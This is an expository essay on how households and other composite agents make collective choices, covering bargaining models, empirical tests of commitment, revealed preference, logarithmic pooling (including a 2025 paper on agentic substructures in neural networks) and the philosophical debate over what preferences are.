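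The shift shows that control of income matters, and it could matter in two ways. If the reform meant that a wife would keep the allowance after a divorce, it improved her outside option, so her husband had to offer her more. If she would have received the money after a divorce under the old rules too, the reform did not improve that option but gave her more say over spending within the marriage.

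Pollak argues that a spouse's bargaining power depends on their wage rate rather than their earnings, which matters when economists use earnings to measure someone's outside option. A wife who has no paid job may take one after a divorce, so her bargaining power depends on what she could earn. A husband who earns more only because he works longer hours does not gain bargaining power. By the same reasoning, being productive at housework or child care strengthens a spouse's position, although income surveys don't record it. Pollak also thinks that economists have paid more attention to income from sources other than work than its share of family budgets justifies, because tests of the unitary model depend on that income.

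A distribution factor is anything that changes the division without changing tastes, prices or total income. Who receives a benefit is one example, and divorce law can be another. Since all such factors affect a couple's spending through the same division, their effects on different goods must be in proportion. If changing who receives the benefit raises spending on children's clothes by 2 and lowers spending on men's clothes by 1, a change in divorce law that raises the first by 4 must lower the second by 2. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, worked out what can be tested and identified using these factors. The method is useful because surveys often cover a single year, when every household faces nearly the same prices.

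### Three Indian villages

Surveys that follow the same people can show whether weights change over time. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) uses data from three villages in southern India. Here the composite is the village and the components are its households. Farmers there have good and bad years at different times and can help each other through gifts and informal loans. If they shared all their risk, each household's consumption would depend only on the village's total. Robert Townsend had found in 1994 that it also depended on the household's own income.

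Ligon and colleagues asked whether the freedom to leave could explain this. They used six years of records for 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara, and converted spending on food and clothing into amounts per adult. They modeled an agreement between each household and the rest of the village. The household's consumption in the first year set its starting weight. After that, the weight changed only when one party would otherwise have left, as the son's weight did when he received job offers.

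The model has three unknowns: how much people dislike risk, how patient they are, and what penalty they suffer for breaking an agreement. Ligon and colleagues searched for the values that brought predicted consumption closest to actual consumption. They did the same for a model in which households share nothing, one in which they share all risks, and one in which they can walk away but transfers depend only on present circumstances. The table gives the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual consumption for each model.

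| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.659 | 0.491 | 0.592 |
| Full sharing | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.685 |
| Free to leave, only the present counts | 0.731 | 0.590 | 0.745 |
| Free to leave, past weights carry over | 0.734 | 0.616 | 0.756 |

Fixed weights fit worse than moving ones in every village. The full-sharing model also fits the data only with strange risk preferences. Its estimate of relative risk aversion is 0.01 in Kanzara and 26.6 in Aurepalle, compared with 1/2 for square-root utility. When the weights move and carry over from one period to the next, the estimates all lie between 1.4 and 1.6. The evidence that past offers still matter is weaker, since the last two rows of the table are very close.

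The model's fit to changes in consumption is more impressive. When a household's share of village income rose, its share of consumption rose by about 28 per cent as much in Aurepalle, 12 per cent in Shirapur and 13 per cent in Kanzara. The version of the model that produced the last row of the table predicts almost no response. Ligon and colleagues therefore re-estimated it to match changes in shares. It then predicted about 12.5, 12.5 and 13 per cent, which is close in two villages but less than half the actual figure in Aurepalle. In this version, the differences between predicted and actual consumption were nearly unrelated to income, with a pooled coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.236 for the model in which only the present counts.

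But the version that matches the changes in consumption predicts far more inequality than the villages had. Richer households consumed less than it predicts. Ligon and colleagues suggest that the rich may dislike risk more than the model assumes, or that larger households, which tend to be richer, may need less per person. The model also leaves out saving. Recorded income exceeded recorded consumption in every year, and in one year in Aurepalle it was nearly three times as large. Ligon and colleagues scaled incomes down until the totals matched. A household with savings would do better outside the agreement, so this omission may affect the constraint they wanted to study.

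### Weights within a marriage

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, tested whether spouses can commit to a plan. If they can, the weight each spouse's preferences get in joint decisions is fixed when they marry. News about one spouse's wage then affects how much the couple spends this year and next only by changing what they can afford. If they cannot commit, the same news also changes the weights, which adds terms to the equation linking one year's spending to the next. Mazzocco estimated the equation with the American Consumer Expenditure Survey and strongly rejected the hypothesis that the extra terms are absent. Under his theory, no model of a single consumer planning over a lifetime can describe a couple who cannot commit to a plan.

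Mazzocco used each household's total spending, so he could reject fixed weights but not estimate how much the weights move. In *Household Sharing and Commitment* (2019), Lise and Yamada used data better suited to estimating this, from the Japanese Panel Survey of Consumers up to 2013. The survey asks married women how much the household spent on the wife, the husband, the children and the whole family, and how the spouses spent their time. It began in 1993 with 1,500 women aged 24 to 34 and added 500, 836 and 636 younger women in later years.

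One study let the wife's weight in household decisions depend on what the couple could have forecast when they married, such as the gap between their expected wages, and on the surprise, meaning how far wages later differed from that forecast. Under full commitment, only the forecast can matter. The study rejected full commitment because the weight moved towards the spouse with the favourable surprise. Only large surprises moved it, as one would expect if a couple renegotiates only when someone would otherwise leave. In the year before a divorce, the weight responded twice as strongly.

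Most of the differences between couples were there from the start. According to a summary of Lise and Yamada's results, the variance of the logarithm of the estimated weight is 0.0278, of which 0.0217 comes from differences between households and 0.0061, or about 22 per cent, from changes within them over the years. An observer who watched one of these couples for a few years and fitted a fixed weight would often be nearly right.

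Differences between households are also harder to interpret. Even when husband and wife have the same wage, the wife spends about half as much on herself as the husband spends on himself. She may have less weight in the household's decisions, or she may care more about what the family buys together, and Lise and Yamada estimate that wives value shared goods more. Changes within a household are better evidence, because each person's tastes are more likely to stay the same from year to year than to be the same across couples.

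How a wage surprise changes a couple's weights depends on when the spouses renegotiate. If they renegotiate every year, only the latest news matters. If they renegotiate only when someone would otherwise leave, old surprises matter too, as the son's lapsed job offer did. Economists used this difference to test full, limited and no commitment against each other with recent data on American couples' working hours. They rejected full commitment and no commitment and found strong evidence for limited commitment, though households differed widely.

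### Tests without a demand formula

All these tests rely on equations that economists chose for tastes or demand, and a wrong equation can produce a false rejection. Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen (2007) avoided this by extending revealed preference to households with several members. They asked whether any utility functions, one for each member, could have produced the purchases through efficient decisions.

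Suppose a household bought one basket when it could have afforded another, and later bought the second when it could have afforded the first. A single consumer maximizing a utility function would not do this if the basket passed up was strictly cheaper each time. But a couple could, because the wife may have decided on the first occasion and the husband on the second. Two observations are therefore never enough to rule out a couple whose members each maximize their own utility.

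Three can be enough. Suppose that in each of three weeks a different good costs 3 while the other two cost 1, and the household spends 30 on 10 units of the dear one. For 20 it could have had what it bought in both of the other weeks. However the husband and wife divided the 30, at least one of these statements then holds about that week:

- One of them could have afforded either of the other weeks' baskets alone, so he or she prefers this week's share to both.
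- Each of them could have afforded the same other basket, so both prefer this week's share to anything they could have had from it.

If the first statement holds in all three weeks, it must describe the same person in at least two of them. That person would prefer each of those two weeks to the other, which is impossible. The second statement also leads to a contradiction, because both people would have to prefer the first week to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No efficient couple could have made these purchases, although three people taking turns to decide could have. Ruling out an efficient couple takes at least three goods and three observations. The rank test needs five goods, but revealed preference needs fewer because it also uses the signs and sizes of the responses.

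Most households pass such tests, but this may be weak evidence. When incomes vary more than prices, a household can often afford in one year everything it could afford in another, so few of its choices can contradict each other. Tests that include choices over time are harder to pass because a household must also be consistent about saving.

*Consume now or later?* tests household choices over time to explain why some households look inconsistent about the future. Suppose a son values next year's benefits at 80 per cent of this year's, his mother values them at 95 per cent, and they give equal weight to each other's view of a shared good. The household discounts the coming year by 12.5 per cent but the eleventh year relative to the tenth by only about 7 per cent, because by then most of the remaining value is hers. If it replans each year with equal weights, it will abandon earlier plans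 even though neither person's preferences have changed. Allowing household members to differ in patience, within limits, accounts for the choices of 98.4 per cent of the sample. However, the sample covers only a short period, so households had few chances to fail the test.

### What would reveal an arbiter

None of these groups has a separate arbiter. The villages share risks by custom, and husbands and wives decide for each other. The evidence therefore supports weights that change, and in some cases depend on past events, but it does not show that a self-interested arbiter sets them. The collective model fits groups with or without such an arbiter, because an arbiter who faces only participation constraints also chooses efficiently.

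Changes in outside options can distinguish a self-interested arbiter from a planner with fixed weights. In the earlier example, a mother and son with square-root utilities have 100 to divide, and she gives him 36 because he would leave if he got less. A planner who put a fixed weight of 0.75 on the son and 1 on the mother would also give him 36.

| Change | Son's share under the mother | Son's share under the planner |
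|---|---|---|
| Household has 120 instead of 100 | 36 | 43.2 |
| Leaving becomes worth 49 to the son | 49 | 36 |
| Leaving becomes worthless to the son | 0 | 36 |

A single consumer could produce the first row but not the second. An offer that the son turns down doesn't change what the household can buy, so a single consumer would not respond to it. The third row reveals the most about tastes, because the son can no longer threaten to leave and the household's choices follow the mother's own utility function. The neighbour can then look for each member's utility function in the choices that member makes when living alone.

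A harder case is a couple who bargain. Each gets more than they would by leaving, and both outside options affect the division. A binding arbiter keeps the whole surplus, and her own outside option has no effect as long as she would rather keep the household together. An observer can therefore look for one person whose prospects elsewhere do not affect how the household divides its money, while everyone else's do. This works only if the arbiter can bind herself, because otherwise the value of living alone also limits which of her promises others will believe. The British reform cannot settle the matter, because it would move spending towards wives whether husbands were the arbiters or the couple bargained. In Lise and Yamada's formula, surprises enter as the gap between the spouses' wages. The formula therefore assumes that good news for either spouse moves the weight, which a test for an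 arbiter would have to leave open.

The observer also has to see who uses what. Food purchases do not show how much the son ate, but the observer can at least tell men's clothes from women's. Demand for such goods can show how much the son's share changes when his outside option changes, but not how large the share is, unless there is a direct record of each person's spending. To find the arbiter's surplus, the observer needs the size of the share and an estimate of how well the son would live if he left.

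Price changes help to locate a component's minimum, such as the least a son will accept to stay in his mother's household. If tools become more expensive only where the household lives, the mother must give her son more money to keep him, but if they also become more expensive in town, his outside option gets worse too and she doesn't have to. A mother who simply cared about her son, or bargained with him as an equal, would have no reason to make exactly this distinction.

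Private tastes are a further obstacle. An arbiter who must give members an incentive to reveal their tastes honestly may choose inefficiently, and her household can then fail the collective tests. A failure could also come from a lack of cooperation or bad data. To tell these causes apart, an observer would need to see the household's choices change with the arbiter's beliefs about a member whose tastes stay the same, and surveys almost never record beliefs.

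A laboratory could supply most of this variation. An experimenter could pay one person to choose for two others, give the others known payments for leaving, and change those payments while the menu stays the same. Existing experiments on groups have mostly addressed other questions. For example, in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) tested whether individual and collective decisions over time are impatient, and whether people keep to them as time passes. They compared individual decisions with collective ones, so their results do not show how a person with a stake of her own would choose for the rest of a group.

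## Whose preferences are revealed

Suppose the neighbour obtains the record that no survey provides, showing what leaving is worth to the son and the husband each year, what the mother has promised them, and what she believes about their tastes. He can now predict everything the household does, but he may still be unsure whose preferences he has found, because "whose" can mean four things.

- **Fit:** whose utility function leads to the same choices as the household's?
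- **Influence:** whose tastes would change the choices if they changed?
- **Benefit:** whose good do the choices serve?
- **Authority:** who settles what the household does?

When someone lives alone, the same person has authority over decisions, benefits from them and influences them. With several people, these roles can be split. A trustee who invests an orphan's inheritance has the authority and the orphan gets the benefit, but the influence may come from a dead parent whose will forbids buying tobacco shares. A utility function fitted to the trustee's purchases would show a dislike of tobacco that neither the trustee nor the orphan necessarily shares.

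### Three simple cases

When the mother's favourite option already satisfies both men, the household's preference is hers in all four senses. The household chooses as she would if she lived alone, so her utility function fits its choices, and she is the one who makes them. If she came to prefer the city, they would all move there, but if the son did, they would stay on the coast unless he would rather leave the household than live there. She also gets what she likes best from every menu.

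Now suppose the household has 100 to divide. The son will leave if he gets less than 36 and the husband if he gets less than 64, and the mother would rather keep nothing than lose either of them. She still has the authority, but the only division that keeps both men gives the son 36, the husband 64 and her nothing. Her utility function fits this choice, but so does any other function that ranks it above every division either man would refuse. Her other preferences therefore don't affect the choice.

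The men's demands determine the outcome, but those demands need not come from their tastes. If rooms in town become more expensive, the son will accept less than 36 even though his tastes have not changed. The division may therefore depend more on the price of rooms than on what anyone wants. Neither man gains much from the arrangement, since each gets only what he could have had by leaving.

When payments can go in either direction at a one-to-one rate, the answers differ in another way. In the earlier example, the household chose the coast, with a total value of 100, over the city, which was worth 60 to the mother and 20 to the son. If the son comes to value the city at 45, its total rises to 105 and the household moves there.

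His tastes influence the choice of town as much as his mother's do, since a unit of value counts the same whoever feels it. But he gains nothing from the move, because she charges him 5 to live in the city. That leaves him with 40, as before, while she has 65 instead of 60. The household's choice of town fits a utility function equal to the total of their values, but the mother has the authority and gets the whole gain.

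### The head of the family

The mother has the authority in all three cases, which is a reason to call the household's preferences hers. Becker went further in his 1974 paper, where the family's utility function was the head's because the head cared about the others. In *A Treatise on the Family* (1981), he made this the basis of a theory of marriage and parenthood. According to Pollak, if Becker's claim is right, the family wastes nothing, the head gets the possible outcome he likes best, and the family buys what a single consumer would buy.

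Pollak objects that these results depend on the rules as well as on affection. The head gets his way partly because the game is "stacked in his favor". Pollak models Becker's family as a game in two ways. In one, an ultimatum game, all of Becker's conclusions hold in a wide range of circumstances, because the head is committed to his offer and cannot improve it after a refusal. But Becker had ruled out such commitments, and he wanted parents to act after their children.

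In a game that respects those conditions, the child acts first and the father then decides how much to give. Becker's conclusions hold in this game only in a narrow range of cases, all of which require the father to be giving the child money. A child who earns so much that his father gives him nothing has no gift to lose, so he has no selfish reason to care about the family's total income.

Manser and Brown (1980) and McElroy and Horney (1981) dropped the assumption that one person sets the terms and introduced models of marriage in which husband and wife bargain. Each has a utility function, and if they cannot agree, each falls back on a default, which may be divorce or an uncooperative marriage. In the usual solution, a spouse with a better default does better in the marriage.

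The example of the mother and son shows how much depends on the rules. Suppose both value money at face value, they have 100 to divide, and living alone is worth 40 to her and 20 to him.

| How they settle the division | Mother gets | Son gets |
|---|---|---|
| She makes a final offer | 80 | 20 |
| He makes a final offer | 40 | 60 |
| They bargain and split the gain equally | 60 | 40 |

The mother's and the son's tastes do not change from row to row. The division fits the mother's utility function when she makes the offer, the son's when he makes it, and neither's when they bargain. A fit with the arbiter's function therefore depends on who can make a final offer as well as on what that person wants. If they also had to choose a town, and could pay each other freely, they would choose the one with the largest total value under each of the three arrangements, so where they lived would not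 show who set the terms.

Even where the head's utility function fits, it may contain other people's tastes. Becker called his head an altruist, but Pollak prefers to call such preferences "deferential", because the head cares about his wife's utility and leaves it to her what she enjoys. His utility is

*W*(his consumption, *U*(her consumption)),

where *U* is her own utility function. If she goes off coffee and takes to tea, the household buys tea, although he feels the same about her as before. His function fits, but she has influence through it. For this reason, Pollak adds, social choice theorists wouldn't call Becker's head a dictator even if he always got his way. Their dictator prevails whatever people want, for example when he wants the children to eat broccoli and they would rather not. Becker's head never wants that.

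A self-interested mother would buy her son the tea too, because it has become the cheaper way to keep him content. But if he had nowhere else to go, she would stop giving to him, while Becker's household head would continue.

The household in Samuelson's 1956 model has a single utility function without needing a head. Its members agree on a social welfare function, which ranks every possible division among them, and keep redistributing their income to maximize it. Economists call this the consensus model. Suppose the function is √*m* + 0.75√*s*, where *m* is the mother's share and *s* is the son's. It could be the private utility function of a mother who is fond of her son, or a rule that two selfish people have agreed to follow. Either way, the son gets 36 out of 100 and 72 out of 200. The two households would choose the same division from any menu, so we can't tell them apart by their choices.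 Pollak similarly notes that if Becker's claim is valid, we can interpret the head's utility function as the family's social welfare function.

If the mother grew less fond of her son, his share would fall in Becker's household but stay the same in Samuelson's, because there her fondness was never part of the agreement, and changing the agreement would take his consent.

### What the components can claim

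The son can argue that the mother's utility function does not predict what the household does, since the household applied for house *q* when she alone would have applied for *p*. Predicting the household's choices requires his utilities as well as hers. His Pareto weight is the weight she must give his utilities to get his consent.

But he can have a large weight and gain little from it. His weight was 0.75 when the household divided 100 and 0.47 when it divided 200, and both times he was exactly as well off as if he had left.

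A change in his tastes can even influence the household to his disadvantage. House *p* was worth 0.5 to him, and the flat they would live in if the landlord refused them was worth 0.2. Suppose *p* comes to be worth 0.8 to him. An even chance of *p* or the flat is now worth 0.5 to him, which is just enough to keep him, so his mother applies for *p*, her favourite house, instead of *q*. Her expected utility rises from 0.55 to 0.65, but he would still rather apply for *q*, which is worth 0.55 to him.

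Components have a better claim to the benefit when there is no arbiter to collect it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) studies composites without an arbiter. It concerns neural networks, which developers train to give high log probability to the text they see. The paper models each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes the agent favours. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave that outcome.

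The composite has a distribution too. To find the probability of an outcome, we multiply the members' probabilities for it, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This is called logarithmic pooling. With two members of equal weight,

*P*(*o*) = √(*P*₁(*o*) × *P*₂(*o*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* does the rescaling. A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own. What it would expect by acting alone therefore has the role of a reservation utility.

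Suppose the son and the husband choose a town in this way, without the mother. Both like the coast best. The son likes the mountains somewhat and the city hardly at all, and the reverse is true of the husband. The table compares logarithmic pooling with linear pooling, which averages the two men's probabilities.

| | Coast | Mountains | City | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 (son) |
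| Husband alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.54 (husband) |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 (each) |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 (each) |

The logarithmic pool moves probability to the coast because a town that either man nearly rules out gets a small product. Each man's risk of getting the town he likes least rises from 1 to 5 per cent, but the better chance of the coast more than makes up for it.

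Lee and colleagues prove that, with at least three outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member gains. With two outcomes there are none. If the choice is only between the coast and the city, and the men put 0.6 and 0.9 on the coast, the pool puts about 0.79 on it. Both men favour the coast, so the man at 0.6 gains because the pool makes it more likely, and the man at 0.9 loses because the pool makes it less likely. If the men have different favourites, both lose.

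Linear pooling cannot make anyone better off without making somebody worse off, however many outcomes there are. It amounts to a random dictatorship, with the weights as the odds. The proof uses a formula for a member's gain:

gain = *H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − *KL*(*P*‖*P*ᵢ).

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and *KL*, which is never negative, measures how far the composite's distribution is from the member's own. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. So the weighted average of the members' gains cannot be above zero, and if one member gains, another must lose.

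Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups are incompatible, meaning that any choice of positive weights leaves at least one member worse off than it would be alone. Also, when a member is itself a composite, a gain for it may not reach its own parts. For example, a family can be better off for joining a village while the daughter is worse off. We therefore cannot settle who benefits until we decide how far to divide agents into parts.

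The results also imply that an observer cannot identify a composite agent's members from its behaviour alone. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different members, from two upwards. An observer can even fix some members in advance and still find others that complete the set. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that the components in their theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

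Their composite also doesn't maximize expected utility in the sense used for the household, because it acts by drawing an outcome from its distribution. A household that maximized any weighted sum of the two men's utilities would always go to the coast, which is worth −0.22 to each of them. An arbiter could take them there and, if she could charge for it, leave each man with the −0.54 he would get alone. Without her, the men keep whatever they gain by pooling.

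### Preferences that belong to no one

In some households, the utility function that fits the choices doesn't describe any member's preferences. The virtual utility that set the size of the workshop combined the son's tastes with the mother's estimate of how likely he was to have different ones. Similarly, the household ranked a coin toss between the two houses above applying for either one, although the mother would rather have applied for *p* and the son for *q*.

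James Buchanan, an economist who studied political decisions, raised a more general doubt in a 1954 article, where he wrote that voting and markets rest on an individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). DBx adds that democracy exists to give each individual a say, because there is no will of the people for it to discover. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered treating the group as the unit that decides and ranking its choices by some social goal. They rejected this approach and treated the individual as the only real decision-maker. They thought the group approach made sense only to someone who sees a group as a kind of organism.

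This doubt remains even if the household passes every test for a single consumer, because for Buchanan it would still consist of three people with preferences and a way of settling their differences. He seems to be right about authority and benefit in a household run by an arbiter, since both belong to particular people. He has less to say about whether a utility function fits the household's choices. A function that belongs to nobody can still predict what the household will do, which may be all a landlord or a shopkeeper needs.

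Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. They count a group as an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them, and they point out that a group cannot always do this by voting on each matter. Suppose the household agrees to move if and only if the new town is affordable and the son can find work there.

| | Is it affordable? | Is there work for the son? | Should they move? |
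|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Husband | Yes | No | No |
| Son | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. To be consistent, the household has to adopt at least one opinion that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group's attitudes as its own, since nobody could work them out by taking the members' votes one question at a time.

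If the arbiter simply decides what the household does, the household is a poor candidate for having preferences of its own, because it acts on her beliefs and goals. It becomes a better candidate when she binds herself. After the son's job offer lapsed, she still owed him 40 a year, though she wanted to pay less and he wanted more. The household's behaviour then followed a commitment that neither would have chosen that year. Still, the commitment was an agreement between two people who each entered it for their own reasons, so Buchanan could accept all of this without granting that the household has preferences.

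### Choices or states of mind

Part of this disagreement is about what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views. Behaviourists hold that preferences in economics only redescribe what people do. Mentalists hold that preferences are real states that explain what people do. Dietrich and List take the mentalist side and compare preferences to electrons in physics.

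Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a behavioural view, on which "someone prefers *a* to *b*" means that they choose *a* over *b*, or would if they had the choice. She does not deny that people have minds, but she argues that they choose in many ways, by habit, on impulse or after long thought, and that a theory of consistent choice can cover them all without settling how a given choice was made. Researchers have also applied decision theory with some success to rats and pigeons. On this view, a household that chooses consistently has preferences of its own, in the full sense.

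In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) defends the mentalist account he gave in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. He defines a preference as a ranking of alternatives by everything the chooser considers relevant. Beliefs and constraints also affect choices, but they are separate from preferences. The mother who applies for *q* therefore still prefers to apply for *p*, but a constraint prevents her. The coin toss at the top of the household's ranking reveals nobody's preference, because it results from both her preference and his refusal.

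Hausman mainly objects that the behavioural view leaves people without preferences over things they never get to choose. The mother decides where the household lives, so the son never chooses a town, but she has to know how he ranks the towns to tell whether he will stay. A behaviourist can answer that he *would* choose the coast if the decision were his. Hausman replies that this describes how the son is disposed to act if he believes he has the choice, and that a disposition that depends on a belief is already a state of mind.

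Beliefs cause a further difficulty. Suppose the mother applies for *q* because she mistakenly thinks the son would refuse to risk *p*. Her choice does not show that she, or the household, ranks *q* higher. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) deals with such cases by accepting a "limited mentalism", which allows beliefs to determine the options someone is choosing from. This is a small concession when the chooser is a person, but with a household it means the neighbour cannot list the options until he knows what the mother believes, so he has to look inside the household to say what it prefers.

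Thoma's argument against mentalism also bears on composites. Ordinary explanations mention coarse desires, such as a wish for coffee. Decision theory needs more detailed objects, such as coffee in the morning when one is not late and there is enough left for one's flatmate, because otherwise people's choices look inconsistent. She doubts that people have states of mind about such detailed alternatives. The household's choices often became consistent only when the neighbour described them in this much detail, for example as a share of 40 in a year after a job offer of 40 had lapsed. Each detail he adds to make the household coherent makes it harder to believe that anyone in it has the preference he has found.

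Hausman answers that fine descriptions are an idealization on either view, since nobody actually chooses between such detailed alternatives. The dispute continues, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the behavioural view has lasted so long despite the criticism.

Mentalism does not have to exclude groups. Thoma says that Dietrich and List count something as a preference if it plays the role that desires play in explaining action, and something in a group might play that role. Hausman accepts Francesco Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, and concludes that his own account covers only human preferences. A household could then have preferences of Guala's kind, though they would come from a mother's calculations and a son's readiness to leave, rather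 than from a judgment, as a person's would.

In the simplest household case, where the son only has to be kept from leaving, Hausman treats the son's refusal as a constraint on the mother, whose preferences stay the same. A behaviourist who lets her beliefs define the menu can leave out the options she knows her son would refuse, and her choices from the rest also reveal her own utility function. If the behaviourist keeps the refused options on the menu, the same choices reveal a ranking with those options at the bottom, which is the household's ranking but not that of any member.
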